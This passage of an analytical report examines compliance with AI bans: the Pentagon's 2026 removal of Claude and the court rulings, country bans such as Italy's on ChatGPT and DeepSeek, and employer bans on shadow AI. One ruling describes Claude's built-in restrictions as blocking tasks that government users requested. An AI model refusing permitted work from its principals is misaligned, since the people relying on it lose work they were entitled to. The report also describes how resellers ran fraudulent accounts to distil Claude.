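Palantir took the narrower reading. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the company still works with Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*). That work is compatible with the order as long as it is not for the Pentagon.

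### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Congress requires challenges under § 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The rest of the case went to Lin in California. The two courts reached opposite results, and for most of 2026 the legal position depended on the statute and agency involved.

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which barred the government from carrying out Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department could still switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but obeyed the injunction and did not ask for an emergency suspension of it.

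Two weeks later the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the determination under § 4713. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable financial harm, but gave more weight to the military's interest in not having to prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor" during a major conflict. The military was still using Anthropic's product in that conflict, but the judges were deciding only whether a court should require it to continue.

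Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, the day Trump's six months ended. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had not met the conditions of § 3252. She reasoned that a department that really feared sabotage by Anthropic would hardly have kept negotiating a contract with the company or discussed working with it on Mythos.

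On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under § 4713 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without intending harm. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate and deceptive subversion. In its commentary *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA warns that the majority's reading could make an ordinary licence restriction count as a security risk.

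Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, but they disagree about the facts. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit saw a customer rejecting a supplier that would not accept an essential term. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not granted a rehearing as of 20 November, but Morse (2026) considered one likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*.

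A court win for Anthropic would not put Claude back into Maven. No court has ordered the Pentagon to buy from the company, and the department has now paid to rebuild its systems around other models. The official who bet on a settlement in March could have returned to Claude at almost no cost, but returning now would require another migration.

### From the Iran war to October

The US military kept using Claude in its operations against Iran after the designation. On 17 March, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, Cameron Stanley, expected it would take over a month before those operations could begin moving to another model, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

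The 180 days had been over for more than a week when Michael gave reporters his 90% figure on 10 September. He expected to finish the remaining tenth by the end of the month. In early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude. Sankar said the same on television on 11 October and added that the change had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He said the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

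The accounts conflict over Maven, the one system Michael had singled out as finished. He said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources said Claude was still in Maven as recently as the week before the Pentagon's October statement.

Both accounts could be partly right. Sankar explained that people who build applications on the platform choose which models they use. Maven could have changed its main model in the spring or summer while some of those applications kept sending requests to Claude. An official counting large systems would consider the switch finished, though an analyst whose application still ran on Claude would not. But Michael said "all", which leaves little room for exceptions.

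Palantir sells the ability to change models easily, so Sankar, like Michael, had a reason to describe the migration as early and painless. His claim of no operational impact is also hard to reconcile with staff going back to Excel in March, unless he meant only Maven. The anonymous sources may have had motives too. It still seems more likely to me that some remnants were left in late September, as the BBC reported, because large software changes usually leave some.

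### Which use broke the order

Much of the use that looks like defiance was lawful when it happened. The table sorts the main cases by the rules in force at the time.

| Use of Anthropic's models in 2026 | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon use until about 1 September, including in the Iran war | Permitted | The phase-out period allowed it |
| Civilian agencies' use from 27 February to 26 March | Uncertain | Trump wrote "immediately" but gave six months to agencies "like" the Pentagon |
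| Civilian agencies' use after 26 March | Permitted | Lin had blocked the directive |
| Contractors' use for customers other than the Pentagon | Permitted after the formal rules replaced Hegseth's post | The department limited its ban to its own work |
| The NSA's use of Mythos from April | Uncertain | The § 4713 determination stood, but the White House was encouraging agencies to adopt the model |
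| Pentagon use from about 2 to 25 September | Uncertain | The 180 days had ended, but Lin had just ruled against the department's removal orders |
| Pentagon use after 25 September | In breach, unless the department had granted an exemption | The deadline had passed and the D.C. Circuit had upheld the exclusion |

The tenth of classified work that Michael described on 10 September was late by the department's own timetable. He announced the delay and gave a new date, so it was closer to an informal extension than to disobedience. The use of Claude in Maven that the BBC's sources described is the clearest candidate for a breach, if it continued after 25 September. The table leaves out private use, such as by the official who paid for Claude at home.

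In the months after the president told agencies to stop using Claude immediately, the military used it in a war, staff were slow to give it up, and the NSA took on a new Anthropic model. These events are little evidence of whether people obeyed the order, because the order allowed them. The government's reasoning is still open to fair criticism, since six months was a long time to leave Claude in targeting software if it was as dangerous as Michael's memo claimed.

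The order did fairly well against its own deadlines. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days and took about 210, if use ended around 1 October. That is one sixth longer than planned, but one contractor had expected the job to take at least a year. The civilian agencies that tried to remove Claude quickly did so in about a week. These figures depend heavily on official statements, and the overrun would be longer if a few forgotten workflows were still using Claude. But those workflows would have to run for many more months before it would be more accurate to say the order had failed.

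The order was also easier to follow because the Pentagon was only changing suppliers. By September, Michael was reporting that Maven's users found Grok "way faster" than Claude. Without a phase-out, the department would have had to choose in March between breaking the order and taking a frontier model away from people using it in a war.

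## Country bans and geographic restrictions

The Pentagon could remove Claude because it controlled the systems Claude ran on and paid the people who used it. A government that bans an AI service for a whole country has much less control. Its citizens use their own phones and computers, and the company that runs the model may have no staff or assets within reach of the country's courts.

### How a country-level restriction works

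Many country bans begin when a regulator orders a company to stop serving people in the country or to stop handling their data. The regulator can fine the company for refusing, but the order works only if the company has something to lose there. In 2023, OpenAI wanted to do business across the European Union, and it obeyed Italy's data protection authority within about a day. When the same authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy.

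A provider that obeys a country's ban has to work out which users are in that country. It usually looks at the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and roughly reveals its location. It may also check the country code of the user's phone number or the origin of a payment card. None of these proves where the person is. A virtual private network (VPN) routes a user's traffic through a computer elsewhere, so the provider sees that computer's location instead. Many companies use VPNs for ordinary security, so a provider that refused all VPN traffic would lose honest customers.

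A regulator can also ask Apple and Google to remove an app from their stores in one country. New users then can't install it, but existing copies and the website keep working unless the provider switches them off.

A state can block a service at the network level without the provider's help by ordering internet companies not to carry traffic to it, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok in January 2026. Users can again get around the block with a VPN, because the internet company sees only a connection to the VPN's server. A state that wants a tight block therefore has to restrict VPNs too, which China does but most democracies don't.

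Finally, a provider can decide on its own not to serve a country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all exclude mainland China. Such restrictions are weakest against middlemen, because anyone who can open an account in a permitted country can sell access to it to someone in a forbidden one.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. OpenAI cut off users in Italy, then restored the service on 28 April after responding to the Garante's concerns.

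ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy banned it, and today's models can do far more, so the episode is a poor guide to how much harm a ban would do now. Researchers study the ban because Italy lost the tool on a known date while its neighbours kept it, which allows a difference-in-differences comparison. For example, if Italian developers did 10% less work after the ban and French developers did 4% less over the same days, researchers would attribute only the extra six percentage points to the ban.

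Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, made the first such comparison within three weeks of the ban. They collected hourly records from GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, for 1,786 developers in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France. Their abstract reports that the Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

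That figure is based only on releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download, by developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. These developers published a release on about 2.4% of days. In the first two working days of the ban, the Italian rate fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the neighbours, which is half of 2.4. Total activity on GitHub showed no clear change, and developers without an affiliation showed no effect on any measure.

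The numbers are also small. About 960 of the Italians had an affiliation, so two days gave them roughly 1,900 chances to publish a release, and the ban's whole effect comes to about 23 missing releases. The margin of error for the fall runs from about 9% to about 91%.

A year later, the two economists replaced this paper with Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. It covers more than 36,000 developers, adds Spain to the comparison and no longer has releases among its main outcomes. Over the first four working days of the ban, Italian developers overall were about as likely as before to do productive work on a given day. They closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests), with the drop mostly among experienced developers. Less experienced developers did slightly more work, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir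 and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code, which beginners could not spot.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, starting eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban. They counted the new projects, saved changes and proposed changes each developer produced in a week, and compared the Italians with similar developers in the other two countries. The Italians produced 8.7% less in the first week of the ban and 6.4% less over the whole ban. The difference disappeared once ChatGPT returned.

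| Study | Developers | Measure | Start of the ban | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, April 2023 | 8,193 | Whether an affiliated developer published a release that day | About 50% lower over two working days | No clear difference over the next three |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, June 2024 | Over 36,000 | Whether a developer did any productive work that day | No clear overall change over four working days | Not covered |
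| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | Amount of coding work in a week | 8.7% lower in the first week | 6.4% lower over all four weeks |

### Why the estimates differ

The gap between 50% and 8.7% comes mostly from what the researchers counted. Releases are rare and easy to postpone. A developer who loses a tool on Friday may test the new version for another two days before publishing it, while writing almost as much code as usual. Because the data included so few releases, chance could also have exaggerated the fall in releases.

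It is harder to explain why one large study found a fall in coding work and the other did not. Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper mainly records whether a developer did anything productive on a given day, so that measure misses a drop from ten saved changes to five, whereas Bonabi and colleagues count every change. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they also count the amount of work. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that four days was too short to capture the ban's effects, but this doesn't fit their own results, which show one of the largest falls during the ban's first week.

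The studies disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell 15.2% among the newest quarter of accounts, with no significant change for anyone else. The 2024 paper found that output rose among the newer half. Both studies use the age of a GitHub account as a measure of experience, which is crude because a senior engineer may have joined recently. The longer study deserves more weight, since it compares the ban with eight ordinary weeks, while the other compares it with four days. Losing ChatGPT probably reduced Italian developers' output modestly, perhaps by between 2% and 11%.

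### What the recovery shows about evasion

Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded from the quick recovery in releases that Italians had found ways around the block. They supported this with data on Google searches and Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. For each measure, they used other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On Monday 3 April, the first working day after the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points above that estimate on an index from 0 to 100, and over the week they averaged about 21 points above it.

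The searches are good evidence that many Italians wanted to get around the block. Bonabi and colleagues also saw searches for VPNs rise during the ban and return to normal when it ended. But not everyone who searches for a VPN uses one, and the searches came from the whole population, so they cannot show what developers did.

The Tor evidence is weaker. Use of bridges, which are unlisted entry points to the Tor network, rose by about 10%, but the number of people connecting in the ordinary way barely changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky reason that people chose bridges because they are harder for firewalls to identify. But a bridge hides the use of Tor from the user's own network, and traffic would have reached ChatGPT's servers from the same exit point with or without one. Somebody in an office that blocks Tor might have needed a bridge, but for most Italians it offered no advantage in reaching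 ChatGPT, so it is odd that ordinary connections did not rise as well.

The recovery may also have happened because developers published releases they had put off, went back to searching forums for answers, or moved to another AI tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out in a later paper that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks. This makes it harder to attribute the recovery to those tools, because the developers whose releases fell and recovered were the ones with an organisation, and they were the least free to use a VPN at work.

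The researchers also disagree about whether substitutes were available. According to the 2024 paper, the chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues reply that Bard reached the EU only in July 2023 and Claude only in May 2024, and that no rival general chatbot was available. They are right about the launch dates, but Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, kept working in Italy throughout the ban, as did GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as the developer types.

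Bonabi and colleagues tested for a switch to Copilot by comparing projects whose programming languages it fully supported with projects whose languages it didn't. Output fell by 5.2% in the fully supported projects and by 8.5% in the others. They treat these figures as similar, and the difference could well be chance, but some switching to Copilot would also produce a smaller fall in the supported projects.

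Their check for VPN use is less convincing. They looked at the first week alone, assuming that few people would have set up a VPN by then, and found much the same fall in output. But search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day. Output also did not recover steadily, as it would have if evasion had kept growing. Compared with the last week before the ban, it was 7.9% lower in the first week, close to normal in the second and third, and 7.4% lower in the fourth.

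Some Italians certainly evaded the block, but none of the three papers estimates how many. In the first section's formula, both e (the share who evaded) and s (the share who switched to something else) are unknown for Italy.

### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

People in China, Russia and Iran never had lawful access to ChatGPT, so their case shows how well a restriction keeps a tool out, rather than how well it removes one that people already use. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT in preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal publishes them.

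Researchers took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. Early ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate", and the classifier learned to detect these and other patterns. In tests, it was right about 97% of the time on abstracts from bioRxiv and medRxiv, which cover biology and medicine, and about 94% of the time on abstracts from arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computing.

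By August 2023 the classifier was flagging about 12.6% of new preprints overall, including about 22% of those from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese rival, didn't open to the general public until the end of that month, so lawful Chinese chatbots can't explain much of the gap up to then.

The paper's abstract gives use as "7.7% higher" in restricted countries, as does the abstract of the journal version, reprinted by Price (2025) in *Journal Article*. The figure is almost certainly in percentage points, because it matches a result of 0.077 for biology and medicine from a check that sorts papers by the last author's country, where 0.01 is one percentage point. The main estimates are 7.9 points for biology and medicine and 2.2 points for arXiv. A relative difference of 7.7% would be much smaller, for example 11.9% against 11.1%.

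Until early February 2023, when Google announced Bard, use was no higher in the restricted countries than elsewhere. On arXiv it was about two points lower, which could be due to chance. When Bao and colleagues sorted papers by the country of the first or last author, it was lower by a statistically significant 2.5 to 2.9 points. The restriction may therefore have kept some people from using ChatGPT for the first couple of months, before a market in workarounds developed. But so few scientists anywhere used ChatGPT in those weeks that most of the papers the classifier flagged were probably false positives.

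A bigger problem is that scientists in China have more reason than those in Britain to use ChatGPT, because they publish in a foreign language. The classifier detects this use, polishing English. Bao and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still higher where ChatGPT was unavailable, but by only 2.2 points. That figure pools all the preprints, so it is not strictly comparable with the 7.9 points for biology and medicine. Even so, demand for help with English seems to explain a good part of the larger gap.

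Bao and colleagues also find no evidence that use would have been higher without the restrictions. Their comparison can't show whether it would have been, because Chinese and South Korean scientists may differ in how well they write English, what they pay human editors, and how much their universities reward papers in foreign journals. For example, if the restriction had cut the share of Chinese preprints with signs of ChatGPT from a hypothetical 35% to 22%, it would have prevented more than a third of the use that would otherwise have occurred, but Chinese use would still be twice the level in countries with access.

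Comparing use within one country before and after it gained access would be a better test. Saudi Arabia gained access in August 2023, and Egypt and Vietnam in November 2023. A jump in use after those dates would suggest that the restriction had been limiting it. These three countries may post too few preprints for a reliable answer, since China, Russia and Iran produce nearly all the preprints from restricted countries.

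The study does show that many scientists in China got around the restriction. Even allowing generously for the classifier's mistakes, well over a tenth of Chinese preprints in August 2023 showed signs of a tool that nobody in China could lawfully get from OpenAI. Bao and colleagues acknowledge, however, that scientists may be unusually able or eager to get around such rules.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

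DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025, and regulators soon asked what it did with users' data. On 30 January the Garante (2025) ordered the two companies behind it to stop processing Italians' data, after finding their answers "entirely unsatisfactory". The order took effect immediately and had no end date. It was based on the same European data protection law as the ChatGPT order, under an article that lets regulators restrict how a company handles data, as Romano explains in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*.

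The two companies denied that the law applied to them, so the regulator had no cooperative provider to carry out its order. This may be why it also asked the Italian government to block the app, according to Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns*. How many Italians kept using DeepSeek is unknown, and anyone with the right equipment could also download the model and run it without the company.

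South Korea chose a much weaker measure. In mid-February its privacy regulator had DeepSeek's app removed from the Korean app stores while it reviewed the company's practices. People who already had the app could keep using it (DW, *DeepSeek*, 2025), and the website stayed open (Nover, *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*). The order was directed at the supplier and concerned new customers, so it did not require existing users to stop.

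DeepSeek's daily use in South Korea fell sharply before the regulator acted, so the fall is not evidence that the restriction worked. About 1.2 million people used DeepSeek on their phones in the fourth week of January, according to an estimate by the data company Wiseapp Retail in PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*. Another tracker, IGAWorks, counted 191,556 daily users on 28 January and 74,688 on 4 February, a fall of 61% in a week.

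Bloomingbit, which published the daily figures, attributed the fall to security worries. Ministries and companies were banning DeepSeek at work at the same time, which must have removed some users. Others had probably tried the new app once and lost interest. DeepSeek later became less popular in China too, where it faced no such ban. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* reports that its average monthly downloads fell by more than 72% from about 81 million in the first quarter of 2025. A further decline in Korea after mid-February would therefore not prove that the app-store removal had worked.

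The evidence that users switched from DeepSeek to ChatGPT is similarly weak. Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads* describes ChatGPT as a beneficiary of the restriction because its daily users in Korea rose from 760,766 on 16 February to 855,979 on 18 February. But 16 February was a Sunday and 18 February a Tuesday, and people use such tools more on working days. The increase of about 95,000 was also larger than DeepSeek's daily audience two weeks earlier. ChatGPT had already grown from about 1.5 million weekly users around the new year to 2.1 million by mid-February.

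Downloads resumed on 28 April, about two months after the suspension, as Reuters reported in *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025). DeepSeek had by then revised its privacy policy and published it in Korean, but it accepted only some of the regulator's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The restriction changed the company's conduct somewhat, but it was never likely to stop people from using DeepSeek and was not really designed to.

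### US models in China

OpenAI refuses users in China, and the Chinese government blocks ChatGPT and has told the country's technology companies not to offer it. Workarounds still appeared soon after the launch. Bao and colleagues describe a trade in ready-made accounts and foreign phone numbers, and intermediaries who pass customers' requests to the model through servers abroad.

For a long time the providers enforced their own restrictions loosely. OpenAI did not begin extra blocking of its programming interface, which developers use to connect their software to its models, until July 2024, although it had kept detecting traffic from China. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, said its eligible Chinese customers could still reach versions hosted outside the country. Some of what looks like evasion from OpenAI's side was therefore lawful business for Microsoft.

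In April 2025 OpenAI started asking organisations for identity documents before giving them access to some advanced models through its API. Anthropic had already restricted access by location, and in September 2025 it also barred any company more than half owned by firms from China or another excluded country, wherever the company operates. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If that is right, Chinese-owned companies had been using Claude heavily through offices in permitted places, which the location rules had not prevented.

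The largest known case of false accounts came to light in February 2026, when Anthropic announced that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million. Anthropic accused all three of distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. According to Anthropic, the developers bought access from commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another took its place. The same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek had reached its models through intermediaries that disguised the source of the requests.

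These are accusations by competitors, and Anthropic was also campaigning for tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China. The counts cover only what the company detected and chose to attribute to the three developers, so the trade could be larger. They average fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could reach that in a few weeks, which helps explain why one account in such a network is hard to tell from a real customer's.

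Anthropic responded by building classifiers that look for patterns of distillation, sharing its findings with other AI companies and cloud providers, and tightening checks on the kinds of accounts that resellers had exploited most, such as those for students and start-ups. Because Claude runs only on servers that Anthropic or its partners control, the company can close a false account the day it finds it. The reseller's customers then lose access until they get another account.

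The measures raise the cost of evasion, and whether that is enough depends on how much each user has to gain. If V is what the forbidden tool is worth to someone, q is again the relative quality of the substitute, and c is the cost and risk of getting around the restriction, then evasion pays when:

(1 − q) × V > c

A Chinese biologist in early 2023 had no lawful chatbot of similar quality, so even a modest benefit justified buying an account. A South Korean office worker who could not install DeepSeek had ChatGPT, which many people preferred anyway, and so had no reason to get around the restriction. Chinese AI developers in 2026 already had strong models, but copying even a small advantage from Claude could be worth a great deal to a company selling a competing model, so these companies would pay a price that would deter almost every ordinary user.

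## Employer bans and unapproved use at work

Employers can enforce a ban in more ways than most governments can, but almost every office worker carries a phone that can access the same chatbots.

### How an employer enforces a ban

The simplest ban is a written policy that lists the forbidden tools and the consequences of using them. Employers who want to enforce the policy add technical controls. A filter on the company's network or on each laptop blocks forbidden web addresses. On devices that the IT department manages remotely, administrators also control what staff can install. Monitoring software records which AI services staff visit, and some of it scans what they paste in for material such as source code or customer records.

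An employee using their own phone on a mobile network bypasses all of this, so the employer can rely only on the written rule. Personal accounts are a problem even on company laptops if the employer has bought a chatbot for its staff. The chatbot's website has to stay open for company accounts, so the filter must also identify which account someone is using. AI features inside other software are even harder to block. Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* reports that about 95% of users in European organisations use applications with AI features built in.

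In May 2023, Samsung banned generative AI on company-owned computers, tablets and phones and on its internal networks, and warned that breaking the rules could lead to dismissal (Carrier Management, 2023). For personal devices, it asked staff only not to enter company information. An engineer could therefore use ChatGPT at home to learn a general programming technique without breaking the rules.

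The previous section's condition for evasion, (1 − q) × V > c, also applies at work, where c is mainly the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. That chance may be high on a monitored laptop, but it is close to zero on a home computer, so even the threat of dismissal adds little to c there.

The US defence official with the private Claude account told Vincent that it cut a four-hour job to 20 minutes. Doing one such job a week that way would save about four working weeks a year. The official's employer was open to AI, and another official at the same conference had told staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. People under that kind of pressure to use AI have a strong reason to look for a better tool if the official one is limited.

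### What the surveys asked

Survey estimates of unapproved AI use range from a fifth of workers to two thirds, largely because their questions differ. The low figure comes from a Lenovo survey that counted people using AI outside their IT department's control, reported in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*.

Section's *Why shadow AI is probably happening in your company* comes closest to measuring whether bans hold, because it separates workers by their employer's policy. It reports that 43% of knowledge workers at companies that ban AI use it regularly, against 64% at companies with no stated policy. About 6% of workers under a ban use AI daily and another 17% at least weekly, so nearly half of those counted as regular users use it less than once a week. Section, which sells AI training, concludes that "Banning it doesn't work", but regular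 use was a third lower under a ban in its own figures. The kind of work may explain some of that difference, since Section finds much of the secret use in healthcare, finance, retail and food, where many jobs offer little use for a chatbot or involve sensitive data.

The high figure is from a survey for PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations. Janke (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*, reports that 66% of office professionals had used AI at work despite believing that company policy did not permit it. This includes people who had done so only once, and some may have been wrong about the policy. Janke also gives the 66% as a share of workers who have used AI, a smaller group.

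PagerDuty also found that 48% of the employees who had used AI outside company policy reported formal consequences, such as a warning. If both results are right, nearly a third of office staff at large companies in four countries have faced formal action over AI. That is hard to believe, and it raises doubts about the first result. Some respondents probably read the questions loosely. If the 48% figure is accurate, much of this use isn't hidden from employers.

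In a survey by TrustedTech, an IT services company, nearly a third of employees said they would keep using AI tools under a ban even if they risked discipline (Help Net Security, *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*). The survey also found unapproved use among 65% of decision-makers and 31% of the staff below them. This makes bans harder to enforce, because managers who use unapproved tools themselves are poorly placed to punish others for it.

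*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a much larger survey, by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. The figure includes employees who put confidential data into approved tools, so it measures rule-breaking in general rather than defiance of bans.

| Survey | Respondents | What counts | Result |
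|---|---|---|---|
| Section | Knowledge workers, number and date not stated | Regular use at a company that bans AI | 43% |
| PagerDuty, from Janke | 1,250 office workers outside IT at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, in Australia, Japan, Britain and the US, April 2026 | Ever using AI at work while believing it was not permitted | 66% |
| TrustedTech, from Help Net Security | US and British employees, number not stated | Saying they would use AI despite a ban and possible discipline | Nearly a third |
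| Melbourne and KPMG, from *Detecting Shadow AI* | 48,000 people worldwide, 2025 | Any use of AI that breaks company policy | 44% |
| Lenovo, from Help Net Security | 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations, 2026 report | Using AI outside the IT department's control | A fifth to a third |

Companies that sell AI services, training or IT systems paid for most of these surveys. They stand to gain if employers decide that bans don't work and buy something instead. The answers may still be accurate, but this interest affects which questions the companies ask and which results they put in the headline.

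Surveys may also miss some use. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people's reports of their own AI use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's. Its own participants worried that colleagues would judge them for using AI, even where they could see that AI use was common. But reports about others can be too high, since everyone on a team may be reporting the same one or two heavy users.

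Interviews give a better idea of why people take the risk. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom admitted secretly using AI at companies that did not allow it. One said that without AI, they had to press a series of buttons to find a chat message while everyone in a meeting waited. Another participant, to whom colleagues sometimes report, had "turned a blind eye" to such use and expected to keep doing so. The sample is tiny and unusual, but these people would lose far more by giving up the tool than the average office worker would.

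### The Danish evidence

The best evidence on employer bans comes from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard worked with the national statistics office to survey workers and link their answers to official records of their jobs and earnings. In late 2024 they got complete answers from about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, including teaching, law, software and office work. Only about 22% of those invited completed the survey. To check whether this distorted the results, the economists had offered randomly chosen groups bigger prizes for taking part. The bigger prizes brought in more people, who gave much the same answers.

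*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports that about 6% of the workers surveyed said their employer prohibited chatbots. Among people with similar characteristics in the same occupations, those whose employers banned chatbots used them at roughly a third of the baseline rate. About 60% of the whole sample had used a chatbot for work, so a third of the baseline would be around 20%.

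That 20% doesn't show how many people kept using chatbots despite a ban. The question was whether they had ever used one for work, so the figure includes anyone who tried ChatGPT in early 2023 and stopped when the ban arrived. But some people who were breaking a ban may have denied it, even to a statistics office.

Humlum and Vestergaard also did not assign the bans at random. Employers may ban AI in the offices where it is least useful, and people who never use it may be more likely to assume it is banned. The results for employers' AI initiatives held up when Humlum and Vestergaard controlled for firms' characteristics and workers' tasks, and when they relied on coworkers' reports of what the employer did instead of the workers' own. But these checks dealt mainly with encouragement, so they provide less support for the results on bans.

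An earlier round of the survey, covering 18,000 workers in the winter of 2023–24, provides more direct evidence that restrictions hold people back. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) looked at people who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took but did not intend to use it in the next two weeks. Of these, 36% gave employer restrictions as a reason, second only to the 42% who said they needed training.

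Where employers did not encourage chatbot use, women were about 12 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used chatbots. Under a ban, about 80% of that gap remained, or nearly ten points, which is large when only about a fifth of people have used chatbots at all. Either men ignored bans much more often than women, or more men had tried chatbots before the bans began.

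The Danish result looks much stronger than Section's, in which use under a ban was still two thirds of the comparison rate. This is partly because Section compared workplaces that banned AI with workplaces that said nothing about it, while the Danish baseline includes workplaces that actively promoted it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the later version of the Danish paper, puts use at about 40% where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training. Compared with that rate, a ban roughly halves use. Chatbots have also improved a great deal since 2024, which gives people more reason to evade a ban now.

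Suppose an office of 1,000 people matched these Danish figures. With no policy, about 400 would have used a chatbot for work, and a manager could ask them what they did with it. Under a ban, the number might fall to 200, but those still using it would have good reason to keep quiet, so the employer would know less about the use that remained.

### What company networks record

Netskope sells software that filters and records employees' internet traffic, and it publishes figures from its customers' systems, which don't rely on people admitting what they use. According to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026), the share of AI users on personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% between October 2024 and October 2025, while the share on accounts managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. The share using both kinds rose from 4% to 9%.

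By a rough estimate, the number of people using personal accounts rose by about 80% over the year, even though their share of AI users fell from 78% to 47%. This is because the number of people using AI applications in the average organisation tripled. For every 100 AI users at the start, 78 were on personal accounts. A year later there were 300 users, 141 of them on personal accounts. Company accounts seem to have brought in many new users without replacing personal ones.

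Employees continued to use personal accounts into 2026. *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026), which summarizes research by the security company Akamai, reports that nearly half of workplace AI conversations go through personal accounts. Akamai counts conversations and Netskope counts people, so their figures agree only loosely.

None of these numbers measures how many people broke a ban. Half of the organisations in Netskope's data have no enforceable data protection policies for AI applications, and many of their employees may be free to log in however they like. The data also leave out phones and home computers that never connect to the company's systems.

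Netskope reports that about 90% of organisations block at least one AI application outright, and that the average organisation blocks ten. It counts a block only if somebody has tried to use the application, so each block stopped a real attempt on a monitored connection. What those people did next is unknown. DeepSeek, which 43% of organisations block, is easy to give up for anyone who can still use ChatGPT.

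Netskope also argues that blocking works, citing the fact that the number of AI applications it tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the number used by the average organisation rose only from six to eight. This is weak evidence because most companies would have ignored nearly all of the new applications anyway. Netskope also has an interest in the conclusion because it sells blocking software.

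### Whether an approved tool solves the problem

Consultants and software companies often advise employers to give staff a good AI tool so that they stop using their own. Gartner (2026), a research company that advises executives, surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in the first quarter of the year. Of those with access to a company AI tool, 88% also used personal ones for business tasks. In Gartner's Australian survey of 574 people, 85% of the employees who were expected to use AI had company tools, and 86% also used personal ones.

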